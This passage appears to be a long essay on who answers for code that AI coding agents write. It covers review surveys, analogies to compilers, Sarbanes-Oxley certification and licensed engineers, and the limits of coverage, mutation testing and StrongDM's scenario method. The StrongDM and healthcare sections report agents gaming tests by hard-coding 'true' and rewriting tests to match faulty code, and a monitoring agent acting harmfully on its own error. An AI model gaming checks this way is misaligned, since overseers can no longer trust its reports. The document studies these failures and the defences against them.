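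These engineers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they had. A quiz at the end of one session can't show whether an experienced programmer who stops reading code for five years gets worse at it. Evidence from outside programming is mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's work at the time but harmed their later performance without it (d ≈ −0.42), mainly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. It also describes an experiment with 211 people in which access to AI raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The people who gained most had used the AI to explain concepts, but they chose to use it that way and may simply have been keener to learn.

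*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) explains why better agents could make the problem worse. A company keeps skilled people for the cases its AI can't handle. As the AI improves, those cases become rarer, and people get less practice with them. The senior engineers who review agents' code today mostly learned by writing and fixing code themselves. Agents now do many of the simple tasks that juniors used to learn from, so a company that counts on having human reviewers in ten years may have to pay separately to train them.

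### What developers do in practice

Kerner reports that 82 per cent of respondents to the LeadDev survey, published in November 2026, said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58 per cent said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11 per cent mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey reached 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it.

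CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe their reviewers are overwhelmed. Still, the answers fit those in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, where 69 per cent of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents. To review agents' code, 63 per cent said they compare the output with the requirements and 56 per cent said they inspect the diff, so for many developers "manual review" no longer means reading every line.

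LeadDev also asked who is accountable for how a change behaves in production when one agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight per cent chose the person who requested the change, and 14 per cent chose the person who approved it. In the contractor example, the most common answer would put the blame on an engineer who typed one sentence, which is close to the result Elish warned about.

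Experienced developers may keep control in other ways. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) studied how they used agents that year. According to Ferris and Bonilla's summary, these developers steer agents through prompts, approve plans before the agent starts and validate the results. A developer who approves a plan can at least say why the change exists, which reviewers used to have to ask the author. But the plan may not mention the line that sets an account to "active", and many developers had far less agent-written code to deal with in 2025 than they do now.

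*Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an engineer at a financial technology start-up who leaves the line-by-line reading to agents. The agents study the diff, run the tests and draft a review. The engineer reads their findings and the exact text that will appear under the engineer's name, then decides whether to post it. By Romanchuk and Bondar's standard, this engineer probably lacks capacity, because understanding has to come from the code itself. But the engineer is judging specific claims about the change, which is more than glancing at a row of passed checks, so the approval falls somewhere between real review and ritual.

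Some people who direct agents can't read the code. Ferris and Bonilla studied a woman without formal training in software engineering who used agents to build and run a healthcare practice's scheduling, payroll and note-taking software. She approved each proposed approach, tried the features on a private copy and decided what went live. This worked for things she could see on the screen, but she couldn't see whether a backup was usable, and several of her monitors confirmed only that steps in the backup process had run. Romanchuk and Bondar attribute the vacuum to the volume of changes, but she could have faced one with a single change.

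### Whether better tools can close the gap

Some developers want tools that make people understand a change before it goes in. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* describes a set-up in which the agent quizzes the developer about the code it wrote and blocks the commit until the developer can explain it. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) proposes turning the record of an agent's work into questions for the reviewer, each linked to the evidence behind it. *Beyond the 'Diff'* proposes drawing the agent's steps as a graph and flagging any that conflict with the system's design, but it doesn't test this on reviewers.

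Agents can also write code that is easier to read. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students understood their code better when the agent had written fewer lines and comments. Agents can also explain any piece of code at any hour, but the evidence that this helps is thin. In the Anthropic trial, the five engineers who asked follow-up questions and requested explanations averaged above 65 per cent on the quiz, while the four who delegated most averaged below 40. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, the six students who asked the agent to explain the project scored 64 per cent, about the same as those who pasted in the task instructions. Both comparisons involve too few people to be strong evidence.

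Romanchuk and Bondar accept that better tools can shift the threshold, but argue that G will outgrow any improvement because companies can always run more agents. That is too strong, since a company only wants so many changes and has to pay for each one. Even so, on the earlier estimate, a reviewer with 2.6 hours a week would need to read 19 to 38 times faster with no loss of understanding to keep up, and none of these tools has shown a gain close to that. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* cites an analysis of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects, in which involving agents was sometimes associated with faster decisions but not with better reviews.

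*The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes that people should stop trying to review code that agents write. It argues that agents can now achieve every goal of review at lower cost, and that making people approve agents' code creates only an appearance of assurance, a point Romanchuk and Bondar also make. But the goals it lists, which are finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team informed, do not include having someone who can answer for the change.

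The number of changes matters much less after something has gone wrong, because the company then has to understand one change rather than thousands. After the theft, an agent could probably find the function that revived the account and explain it within minutes, in time for the three-day deadline. Before the release, the same agent could have told the engineer exactly which accounts the function would reopen. But participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study got little from asking an agent in general terms to check its work, and did better when they tested a particular requirement. So the engineer would have had to think of asking about revoked accounts.

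## Answering for work one has not read: compilers, managers and licensed engineers

People may be able to answer for code that agents write without reading all of it. Programmers answer for software without looking at the machine code that their customers' computers run, chief executives sign accounts that other people prepared, and engineers seal drawings that their juniors made. Most people would still hold them all accountable. But each of them relies on something in place of reading, and a company that uses coding agents may not have it.

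### Programmers and their compilers

*Worth Reading* (2026), a post on a networking blog, sums up a popular argument before rejecting it: people supply the intent, the tool turns it into code, and nobody ever looked at a compiler's output either. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Programmers answer for their programs without reading the machine code that a compiler makes from them.
2. They can do this because they have good reasons, other than reading, to trust the compiler.
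3. A coding agent turns a request into source code much as a compiler turns source code into machine code.
4. People have, or could get, equally good reasons to trust the agent.
5. Therefore a person can answer for an agent's code without reading it.

Premise 1 is true now, but programmers had to be persuaded. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that before 1954 almost all of them wrote machine instructions directly or in a notation close to them. They were convinced that no program could write efficient instructions, so they worried more about speed than about errors. Backus proposed FORTRAN to IBM largely because programming and debugging accounted for up to three-quarters of the cost of running a computer.

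IBM sent the FORTRAN compiler to customers in April 1957, and programmers who stopped reading its output could still get help from the people who had built it. The output often astonished those builders, and some of its instructions matched no statement in the source, but Backus could name the colleague who could explain each kind of surprise. IBM also gave every customer site a complete listing of the compiler, four or five inches thick. When customers reported faults, one member of the team passed each report to whoever had written that part, then sent corrections to every site.

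By the 1960s several manufacturers were selling compilers for the same languages, and the US government needed to know which ones followed the official standards. Frances Holberton and Elizabeth Parker of the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wrote programs that exercised every feature of the language. NIST's *FORTRAN Test Programs* explains that having a skilled programmer read each compiler would have been too subjective for an official judgement and might have taken very long. A compiler that passed the tests became eligible for purchase by federal agencies. No finite set of tests could prove a compiler correct, but these were the same for every manufacturer and were not written by the manufacturers themselves.

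The Shape of Code's *Compiler validation used to be a big thing* (2019) describes an official scheme in which manufacturers paid to have someone come and watch their products pass validation tests. At its peak, the list of approved products had nearly 1,000 entries, not all of them compilers. The scheme closed in 1998 because too few manufacturers were left to pay for it.

A compiler can pass a fixed set of tests and still produce wrong code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years generating random programs, compiling each one with several compilers and comparing the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler had to be wrong. They reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code without any warning. When one widely distributed compiler compiled a five-line check of whether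 1 is greater than 255, the resulting program returned "true".

Compilers came to deserve trust although they were never free of faults. Developers fixed most of the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported in the two main open-source compilers. By 2019, one of the researchers could run a million random tests on one of those compilers overnight and find no bugs. Premise 2 holds because people outside the manufacturer could test a compiler and its developers could repair it.

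### Where the comparison fails

A compiler always produces the same output from the same input, but an agent may not. In Thoughtworks' *Should we still design code for humans?* (2026), the engineer Valentina Servile points out that an agent asked to build a feature five times will probably produce five different solutions. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, concludes that nobody can certify an agent as they could an older code generator, so trust has to come from the checks around it.

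This difference matters less than it seems to. In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi (2026) had an AI system write ten versions of a small access-control program, each from the same written specification and without drawing on earlier versions. All ten passed the same tests, which included 1,000 random requests. Code that differs from one run to the next can evidently behave in the same way, at least for a small program with a thorough specification.

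In Di Santi's specification, a rule denying access overrides a rule allowing it. The access company's one-line request did not cover revoked accounts. Ten agents working from that request might well have each written a function that revives a revoked account, and a deterministic agent would have made the same mistake every time.

Premise 3 is the weaker one. A compiler's input states completely what the program should do, and a programmer wrote it. To make their comparisons work, Yang and colleagues had to generate only programs with a single meaning, so they avoided 191 kinds of operation that the language leaves undefined. A request in English rarely has a single meaning. If one agent lets managers revive revoked accounts and another doesn't, we can't tell from the request alone which is wrong. An engineer who doesn't read an agent's source code may know only the request, while a programmer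 who doesn't read machine code still knows the program's rules from the source.

Di Santi cites GeneXus, a business software generator whose users never read the Cobol or Java it produced. Instead, they read and maintained a formal description of the data and business rules. A team could do the same with an agent by writing much fuller specifications, though Servile warns that a precise enough specification starts to look like code.

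Agents can also interfere with their own tests, as Ferris and Bonilla note in their study of the healthcare operator. No compiler changed Holberton and Parker's programs to make tests pass. A company can largely prevent such interference by keeping some tests where the agent can't edit them, so the problem is more with the set-up than with the compiler analogy.

Repair is harder to arrange. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, accepts that compilers have bugs, but argues that developers can find a bug in the compiler's source, fix it and add a test that catches it if it comes back. Nobody can yet do this with the billions of numbers inside a language model. The access company could repair its function and add a test for revoked accounts, but it couldn't repair whatever led the agent to treat expired and revoked accounts alike, so the next feature might contain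 the same mistake. Written rules, like those that Lopopolo's team at OpenAI kept adding, make this less likely but don't rule it out.

The model may also change without the team doing anything. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a compromised model could spread faults through everything it generates, much like Thompson's compiler, and recommends fixing the model's version and logging every run. This is sensible even without tampering, because a year of good results with one model is only weak evidence about its replacement.

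### Company officers who certify the accounts

Managers are a closer comparison than compilers because they too give incomplete instructions to someone who must use judgement. US law sets out in some detail what the most senior managers answer for.

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting frauds, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to certify each annual and quarterly report. According to the text on FindLaw, they certify that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. The section doesn't require them to check the invoices behind the report.

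The officers do have to take responsibility for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to catch errors and fraud. The statute, as Justia reproduces it, requires them to have designed these controls so that others in the company bring them important information, and to have recently evaluated whether the controls work.

An officer can leave the ledgers unread because other people have read them. The accountants know where the figures came from, and they have jobs and reputations to lose. Many companies also have lower-level managers sign similar statements, so the officer's signature rests on a chain of people who can answer questions. If agents wrote, tested and reviewed a change, the chain stops at the person who requested it. An agent started after a failure can analyse the code, but it has no record of the original work unless the company kept one.

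In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a US federal appeals court held that an officer who certifies a filing must do more than sign it. The court reasoned that "one cannot certify a fact about which one is ignorant" and that officers need a sufficient basis for believing the certification is accurate (Posner 2016). In another passage, quoted by JD Supra, the court said that a signature means the signer has read the document. The SEC has brought charges on this ground, alleging that one chief executive signed a filing and its certification without reading either, as Posner reports in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*.

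The court in *Jensen* did not decide whether an officer who is honestly mistaken has broken the rule. According to Midpage, one judge would have required the SEC to show that the officer knew the certification was false or was at least reckless.

An approval on a pull request is much vaguer than an officer's certification. Suppose an engineer at the access company approves the contractor feature without reading it. Her approval is false if it means "I have reviewed this code". She could truthfully give it without reading the code if it means "the tests cover our rules on accounts, and I know of no reason to hold this back", but she would first have to find out which rules the tests cover. A company that wants people to answer for unread code could start by having them state what they are certifying.

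Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit Issues SOX Opinion* reports that the same court also let the SEC recover pay from officers whose company had to correct its accounts, even if the misconduct wasn't theirs. This gives officers a reason to spend money on controls, though it may seem harsh. A software company could likewise recover the bonus of the director who ended human review.

### Licensed engineers and responsible charge

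In the United States, a licensed professional engineer puts a seal on the plans for a bridge or a building, and can lose the licence for sealing work improperly. The engineer must have been in responsible charge of the plans, but need not have drawn them.

For direct supervision, the Texas licensing board requires an engineer to have control over the work and detailed professional knowledge of it. The engineer must personally make the engineering decisions, or review and approve them before anyone carries them out. Florida's rules also require the engineer to be able to answer questions about those decisions, such as why the design uses one material and not another, in enough detail to leave no doubt that the engineer is competent to do the work.

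These rules give little support for approving unread code. An engineer in responsible charge can leave the drafting and most of the arithmetic to others, but must make the decisions. In the contractor example, someone had to decide what an extension does to a revoked account, but the agent's code settled this without anyone noticing that a decision was needed. A company could ask its agents to list their design decisions for a person to approve, which would take far less time than reading the code, but the list would probably have omitted this one because nothing in the request marked it as a choice.

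Texas tried to bring programmers under these rules. In June 1998 its board recognised software engineering as a field in which engineers could hold a licence. But a bill in the Texas Legislature the following year would have stopped the board from issuing such licences until it had carried out an advisory committee's recommendations.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, declared its opposition to licensing software engineers in 1999. A year later it withdrew from a joint committee that it thought had become too closely tied to licensing. *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (White and Simons, 2002) gives the reasons. Candidates would have had to pass examinations on subjects such as fluid mechanics, which have little to do with programming. The public would also have taken a licence as an authoritative assurance that its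 holder could produce reliable software, and the ACM's council thought the field was too immature for anyone to promise that.

A national examination, developed by several engineering bodies and the Texas board, followed in 2013 anyway. NCEES, the council that ran it, counted only 81 candidates in five sittings and announced that it would stop offering the examination after April 2019. IEEE-USA InSight attributes the low turnout to the general engineering examination that candidates had to pass first, because many competent programmers had the wrong background for it. Most of them also had little to gain, since employers and customers rarely asked for a seal on software.

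As a result, the person who approves a software release in the United States usually has no professional licence and answers to no licensing board. The ACM's objection to licensing, that the field's knowledge is immature, also partly applies to agents. A second engineer can check a bridge design by settled methods, but there is no agreed way to audit software that agents built and tested, as the Stanford essay on StrongDM pointed out.

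### Seemann on who signed the release

Robert C. Martin is the programmer who wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on making programs easy to read. In July 2026 he announced that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote, and relied on many tests and quality checks instead. He has since moved away from this practice somewhat. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) starts from his announcement.

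Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then thought that this was an old programmer's reflex, because reading never caught everything. Even programmers who write tests before code miss cases that don't occur to them. Seemann compares unread software to self-driving cars, which don't have to be perfect, only better than human drivers. Seemann doesn't claim that unread software has met that standard, but sees no inherent barrier to it doing so.

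Some defects do far more harm than others, so their severity matters as well as their number. Seemann separates errors that a company can put right, such as a miscalculated discount, from those it can't, such as a fatal dose of radiation. A process that halved the number of defects could still be worse if more of the remaining ones couldn't be put right.

Seemann then supposes that a process in which no one reads the code really does produce fewer defects, and asks who will answer for those that remain. In an imagined trial, a programmer protests that the AI wrote the bug. The judge replies that the programmer signed off on the release, and that a court can imprison a person but not a language model. Seemann thinks courts are likely to assign responsibility without much regard for how companies now make software, but doesn't claim that this would be fair.

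An earlier post on Seemann's blog, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), predicted that the scapegoat would usually be someone at the bottom of the organisation. It cited James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's diesel emissions scandal. But Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy, having helped develop software that he knew would cheat the tests. His case shows that engineers can go to prison for what they knowingly build, which is different from approving code they didn't understand. An American court also gave a Volkswagen manager a longer sentence than Liang's.

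A criminal conviction normally requires more than a signature, such as proof of intent or serious negligence, and in a civil case the company usually pays. Seemann's fear is more realistic inside the company, where a manager can dismiss whoever approved the change without having to prove anything in court.

### Accountability or choosing whom to blame

Suppose two engineers each approve a change without reading it. The first knows which rules the tests cover, has decided the change is low-risk, and could have held it back. The second has 60 approvals to finish by evening, and her manager overrules her when she delays one. If both changes go wrong, the records of the two approvals will look the same.

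If asked to justify the approval, the first engineer can describe a judgement that others can examine and perhaps criticise, while the second can say only that pressing the button was her job. The company can still punish her, so she is accountable by Bovens's definition, but neither her explanation nor her punishment will make the next release safer. She is close to being a moral crumple zone, and the manager who set the quota should be the one to explain. When a signer has neither the information to judge a release nor the power to stop it, having her sign without understanding is a way of choosing whom to blame.

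Seemann expects people to gamble that nothing will go wrong, and points to Tesla's driver-assistance system, which the Danish authorities approved in June 2026 on the condition that the driver remains responsible. An attentive driver can at least take the wheel, but the second engineer can't stop a change, however closely she looks at it, because her manager overrules her.

### What the precedents have in common

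People can answer for unread work if they have good evidence about the process that produced it. Compilers had tests that their makers hadn't written, and officers have to evaluate their controls regularly. The access company had four tests, which the agent wrote from the same sentence as the code. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how much harm a failure would do. Osmani, who helps build a tool that writes code, expects teams to stop reading sooner where unread work is easy to check and failures are easy to undo. The company can correct a badly placed button in the next release, but it can't get back records that a thief has copied.

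There must also be someone who can answer questions about the work. IBM's customers could reach the people who had written FORTRAN, an officer can question the accountants, and an engineer in responsible charge has to answer in person. When an agent writes the code, someone can fill this role without reading it, but only if they know what the product must and must not do and why the company thought the change was fit to release.

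The person accountable for software must be able to stop its release. An officer can refuse to sign, and an engineer can withhold the seal. The healthcare operator whom Ferris and Bonilla studied kept that power although she could not read her agents' code. To use it well, she needed to know what each check had measured and what conclusions its result could support.

The access company could have met all these conditions for the contractor feature with fairly little effort. It could have required someone who knew the account rules, and who had the power to refuse, to sign a list of the rules the tests covered. Revoked accounts would have been missing from the list, and that person would have had a reasonable chance of noticing.

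## Tests as a substitute for reading

That list would have been short, because the access company had only four tests for the new function. A test oracle is whatever determines whether a test's result is correct. For example, one of the company's tests extends an expired contractor's access and then tries to log in. Its oracle is the expectation that the login will succeed.

An agent can generate test cases quickly, but it needs a source for the correct results. Suppose the agent had thought of trying a revoked account. Without a rule to follow, it might have guessed that the account should open and written a test that expects this, which the faulty function would have passed.

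### Coverage and mutation testing

Teams that don't read the code often measure how thorough their tests are instead. The simplest measure is coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. The access function has seven lines below its heading. The test with the wrong manager runs the manager check and its refusal, and the test with a past date runs the date check and its refusal. The two successful extensions run the last three lines. Together the tests run all seven, so coverage is 100 per cent.

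Coverage shows that a line ran, but not that any test would fail if the line were wrong. Mutation testing checks this with a tool that makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) defines a mutant as killed if a test passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, and the mutation score as the share of mutants killed.

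Here are eight mutants of the access function:

| Planted fault | Test that fails |
|---|---|
| Remove the check on the manager | Request from another department's manager |
| Reverse the check on the manager | Extension for a current contractor |
| Remove the check on the date | Request with a past date |
| Reverse the check on the date | Extension for a current contractor |
| Accept today's date as well as later ones | None |
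| Leave the end date unchanged | Extension for a current contractor |
| Leave the status unchanged | Login after an expired account is extended |
| Don't save the changes | Login after an expired account is extended |

The tests kill seven of the eight mutants, a score of 87.5 per cent. The eighth survives because no test uses today's date. The agent can add one, which raises the score to 100 per cent and improves the tests without anyone having to read the function.

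The function still reopens revoked accounts. The fault is a missing check, and both measures assess only the lines that exist. Adding the two missing lines that refuse revoked accounts would lower both scores. None of the five tests uses a revoked account, so the refusal would never run and coverage would drop to eight of nine lines, or 89 per cent. A mutant without the new check would also survive. An agent told to raise both scores to 100 per cent would then have to test a revoked account, but only because someone had already put the rule into the code.

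### How good agents' tests are

A fairer way to evaluate a test suite is to plant faults that break particular requirements and see whether the tests catch them. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did this for 165 open-source programs in *TestSuiteBench*. They gave coding agents a detailed specification of each program, typically more than 5,000 words long, and asked for a complete set of tests. They then ran the tests on an average of 74 faulty versions of each program, each of which violated a single requirement.

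The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, killed 55.5 per cent of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra killed 50.1 per cent, and the other four models killed fewer than 40 per cent. The same models were much better at writing the programs, and their versions passed up to 93 per cent of the reference tests. Egashira and colleagues conclude that "agents can build software they cannot verify".

Many of the missed faults appeared only with certain combinations of inputs. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, but the mutant ignored the second. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault by testing with two paths, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested with only one and missed it. Sol's test suites were about a fifth the size of the reference suites. Letting Sol reason for longer raised its score from 31.3 to 46.5 per cent, at about five times the cost.

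These results don't show that people would have done better, because an agent also built the reference tests, working from each project's existing tests and the behaviour of the finished program. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) did compare agents' tests with people's. Claude's tests had an average mutation score of 75 per cent, Cursor's 65 and Codex's 55, against 57 for people's. All three agents' tests had higher coverage than people's. Two studies of open-source projects had similar results. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found that agents' tests added about as much coverage as people's, and *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that agents used somewhat more weak checks than people but were not dramatically worse.

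An agent's tests are probably about as good as those a human team would have written. Human teams usually had someone read the code as well, and tests are a weak replacement for that reading if they miss 43 per cent of planted faults, as the human-written ones did.

Agents can also copy a fault from the code into the tests. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models write tests for programming exercises, given the task description and either a correct or a faulty solution. When the solution was correct, 73.9 per cent of the tests were accurate, meaning that a correct program would pass them, compared with 47.1 per cent when it was faulty. The share of known bugs that the tests detected fell from 47.4 to 38.1 per cent, and on 41 real-world tasks it fell from 13.5 to 7.1 per cent.

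This is probably because a model treats the code it is given as evidence of what the program should do. If the function reopens every account, the model may write a test that requires it to do so. Any later change that fixed the fault would then fail the test, and an agent might undo the fix. Huang and colleagues warn that tests written early in a project, while the code is still immature, are more likely to build in errors.

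One remedy is to write the tests before the code exists. When the models were given only the task description, their tests were accurate 72.4 per cent of the time on average, almost as often as with correct code, but detected 40.6 per cent of the bugs, barely more than with faulty code. Writing tests first therefore seems to prevent wrong tests more than it prevents missed bugs. The models in this study date from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the effect may well be smaller now. Writing tests first would make no difference to the access company, because its agent would still have only one sentence to work from.

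*I No Longer Read My Agents' Code* (Bouchery, 2026) describes using a fuller version of this approach for some months on a real project. Before any code exists, an agent reads a written specification and derives test cases in ordinary language, including as many unusual cases as it can find. It later turns them into a script that runs without a language model, so the model can't invent a result. Bouchery admits that the results are still only as reliable as the tests.

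### StrongDM's scenarios

Agents sometimes pass tests without doing the task. StrongDM's three-person AI team, which started work in July 2025, had a rule that people must not write code and another that they must not review it. McCarthy (2026) recalls in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that, early on, the agents didn't get very far until the team added tests, and then began taking shortcuts. A function that always returns "true" will pass a narrow test for which "true" is the right answer. If the tests are in the code base, an agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code.

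McCarthy, a co-founder of StrongDM, says the team tried to solve this with what it calls scenarios. Each one describes a user's task from start to finish, such as extending a contractor's access and having the contractor log in. The team often stores scenarios outside the code base, much as machine-learning researchers hold back some examples from training to see whether a model has learned anything general. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, compares the method to hiring an outside team of testers, which is effective but has always been expensive.

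A language model evaluates the results, because much of StrongDM's software contains AI and can respond differently each time. The team therefore now measures "satisfaction" instead of whether every test passed. It runs each scenario many times and estimates what fraction of all the runs would probably satisfy the user. The test results now depend on a model's estimate of what a user would accept, which suits software whose output varies but adds another source of error.

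StrongDM's software also has to work with other companies' services, including the login service Okta, the messaging service Slack and Google Docs. Running thousands of scenarios an hour on the real services would exceed their usage limits, and some failures would be too dangerous to try, so the team had agents build replicas of six services. According to Willison, the agents worked largely from public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the replicas, aimed to make each one fully compatible with the popular software libraries programmers use to connect to the real service. A scenario can still pass on a replica and fail on the real service if the two differ in a way that isn't evident from the documentation or the libraries.

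StrongDM reserves human effort for specifying what the software should do and correcting the system as a whole. The method is expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use has room for improvement. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting at that price.

McCarthy's account describes how the method works but not how well, since it gives neither a satisfaction score nor a count of the defects that reached customers. Delinea has since acquired StrongDM, as Ordman (2026) announced in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*. Delinea has a joint product with the security-key maker Yubico that ties critical automated actions to a verified human approver and offers "human-gated deployment". Delinea evidently expects some customers to want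 a person to approve releases, though this doesn't mean that StrongDM's team has dropped its rules.

### What a satisfaction score tells a customer

Suppose the access company adopts StrongDM's method and adds an AI assistant that lets managers ask for extensions in ordinary language. It writes four scenarios and runs each of them 50 times:

| Scenario | Runs | Runs likely to satisfy the user |
|---|---|---|
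| Extend a current contractor's access | 50 | 50 |
| Reopen an expired account | 50 | 50 |
| Refuse another department's manager | 50 | 49 |
| Extend access for a whole project team | 50 | 47 |
| Total | 200 | 196 |

Satisfaction is 196 out of 200 runs, or 98 per cent. The company then adds a scenario in which the project team includes a contractor whose access has been revoked, and the software reopens the account in all 50 runs. Satisfaction falls to 196 out of 250, or 78.4 per cent, although the software has not changed. The score depends heavily on which scenarios somebody thought of.

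A larger set of scenarios could hide the fault even if it included revoked accounts. With 100 scenarios of 50 runs each, the software could fail the revoked-account scenario every time, pass all the others, and score 99 per cent. An average also gives a clumsy message the same weight as a reopened account. A company could reduce this problem by requiring a perfect score on the scenarios where a failure would do serious harm, but it would have to identify them first.

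Whether the software succeeds also depends on which user it has to satisfy. The manager who extended access for the project team got what he asked for, and a model judging that run might well count it as a success. Those harmed were his employer and the people named in the stolen records, none of whom took part in the run.

A score of 98 per cent is therefore of little use to the customer whose records were stolen. It indicates how often the software will work for real customers only if they use it much as the scenarios do. Even then, if managers made 10,000 extensions a month, about 200 would go wrong, and the score wouldn't show how badly. The customer needs to know whether the company ever tested the software with a revoked account. The list of scenarios would show that, so it would be more useful in a dispute than the score.

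### Robert C. Martin's constraints

Robert C. Martin defends not reading his agents' code by pointing to many different checks rather than one score. In the post of 23 July 2026 that Seemann quotes, Martin says he can benefit from his agents' productivity only if he doesn't read the code. He surrounds the agents with "extreme constraints": unit tests, which check small pieces of code; Gherkin tests, which describe behaviour in structured plain English; quality-assurance procedures; coverage; mutation testing; and many others. He has very high confidence in the result because the code has had to "run the gauntlet of all of my constraints and tests".

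He had been moving in this direction for months. In an April post, discussed in Codeminer42's *Stop Reading AI Code. Start Measuring It. (A Rails Playbook.)*, he argued that people should stop reviewing AI-written code line by line and instead measure its test coverage, mutation score, module sizes, dependencies between modules, and the number of separate paths through each piece of code. The Codeminer42 writer first dismissed the idea, then admitted to only skimming AI-written code anyway. Osmani's *Agentic Code Quality* makes a similar case for quality gates, which automatically block code that fails their checks.

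Martin's argument is strongest when his checks are compared with the skimming that many teams now do. A mutation tool, unlike a tired reviewer, applies the same standard to the thousandth change as to the first. But several of his constraints measure the form of the code. Short modules with few paths are easier to maintain, but the access function is already short and simple, so it would probably pass all of these checks. Only the Gherkin tests and the quality-assurance procedures could have caught its fault, and only if someone had thought to include revoked accounts.

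Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes Martin comparing his agents to a compiler; he doesn't review the output of either. He has learned to "trust, within limits, the output of a properly constrained AI". As with compilers, that trust is meant to come from the checks, so what happened to them afterwards matters.

In August, Martin was still working hard to control the agents. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes posts from that month in which he says he barely looks at the code. One agent diagnoses problems in the running program, and others fix them, audit the fixes and repair whatever the audit finds. But Martin advises people to read an agent's audit of its own work "very carefully", especially the part about gaps and things it did not do. He estimated that he worked about five times faster overall, although agents did some small tasks ten to twenty times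 faster than he could. Goldsmith attributes the difference to the time the checks take.

By September, Martin had changed his mind about the constraints. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes him as saying that the agents had improved so much that "the need for my harness was obviated", and that all but the loosest constraints might now be unnecessary. Fowler also complains that Martin's posts about his method gave too little detail.

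Martin had not gone back to reading the code, and he now relied less on the checks as well, which makes his position harder to defend. In July, if a customer had asked why he released a faulty program, he could have shown the tests it had passed and explained why he thought they were enough. The claim that agents have become much better may be true, but it is about agents in general and gives the customer no information about that program.

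### The healthcare platform

The healthcare operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study couldn't read her agents' code, so she relied entirely on checks. Her platform was subject to US health-privacy law. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

At the start of each session, the main agent reread a rulebook and a list of unfinished work, because it kept no memory of earlier sessions. After it wrote a feature and ran the tests, a separate agent that hadn't seen the development conversation reviewed the change. The operator then tried it herself. For hard decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies and compared their answers. The coding agents had no access to the practice's live data, so they couldn't damage it directly even if a test was bad.

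"I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. When something broke, an agent fixed it and looked for similar problems elsewhere. To check that a test could catch a failure, she had the failure recreated and confirmed that the test failed. This is mutation testing limited to faults that someone had reason to worry about.

Ferris and Bonilla then compared her checks with four outside references that nobody had consulted while building them: two lists of common security risks from the security organisation OWASP, a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, and the relevant parts of the US health-privacy rules. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82 per cent. This is a good result for someone with no formal training, although the models had probably been trained on these public lists. It shows that the checks existed, not that they all worked. Such lists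 are also general, so they can include a requirement to control who has access, but not a rule that a contractor dismissed for misconduct must never get back in.

The backup monitors, which confirmed only that steps had run, were not the only checks that misled her:

- An audit stopped running, and nothing reported this as a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had produced a result. If 100 checks were due, 20 never ran and the other 80 passed, a report like this would show 100 per cent.
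- A monitor mistook a long-running task for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The last of these did the most damage, because the monitor could act on its own mistake. The others left the operator believing that things were fine. Ferris and Bonilla derive four questions from these incidents for anyone relying on tests. Does the check measure the outcome that matters, or only something easier to measure? Is there evidence that it ran? Do missing results stay visible? Can a wrong result trigger a harmful action before anyone looks at it?

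The study covers one platform and one operator, who helped create both the software and the rules for supervising it. It can't show that her method led to fewer faults than ordinary development would have. But it includes failures that a company writing about its own product might have left out, so it is more useful than StrongDM's account for judging what tests can miss.

### Who answers for the choice of tests

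Tests can take over much of the search for defects. They are better than readers at catching a fault that somebody has already thought of, because they repeat the same check after every change. Readers are more likely to notice a problem nobody has anticipated. For example, a reader who knew the access company's rules might have seen the line that sets every account to "active" and wondered about dismissed contractors.

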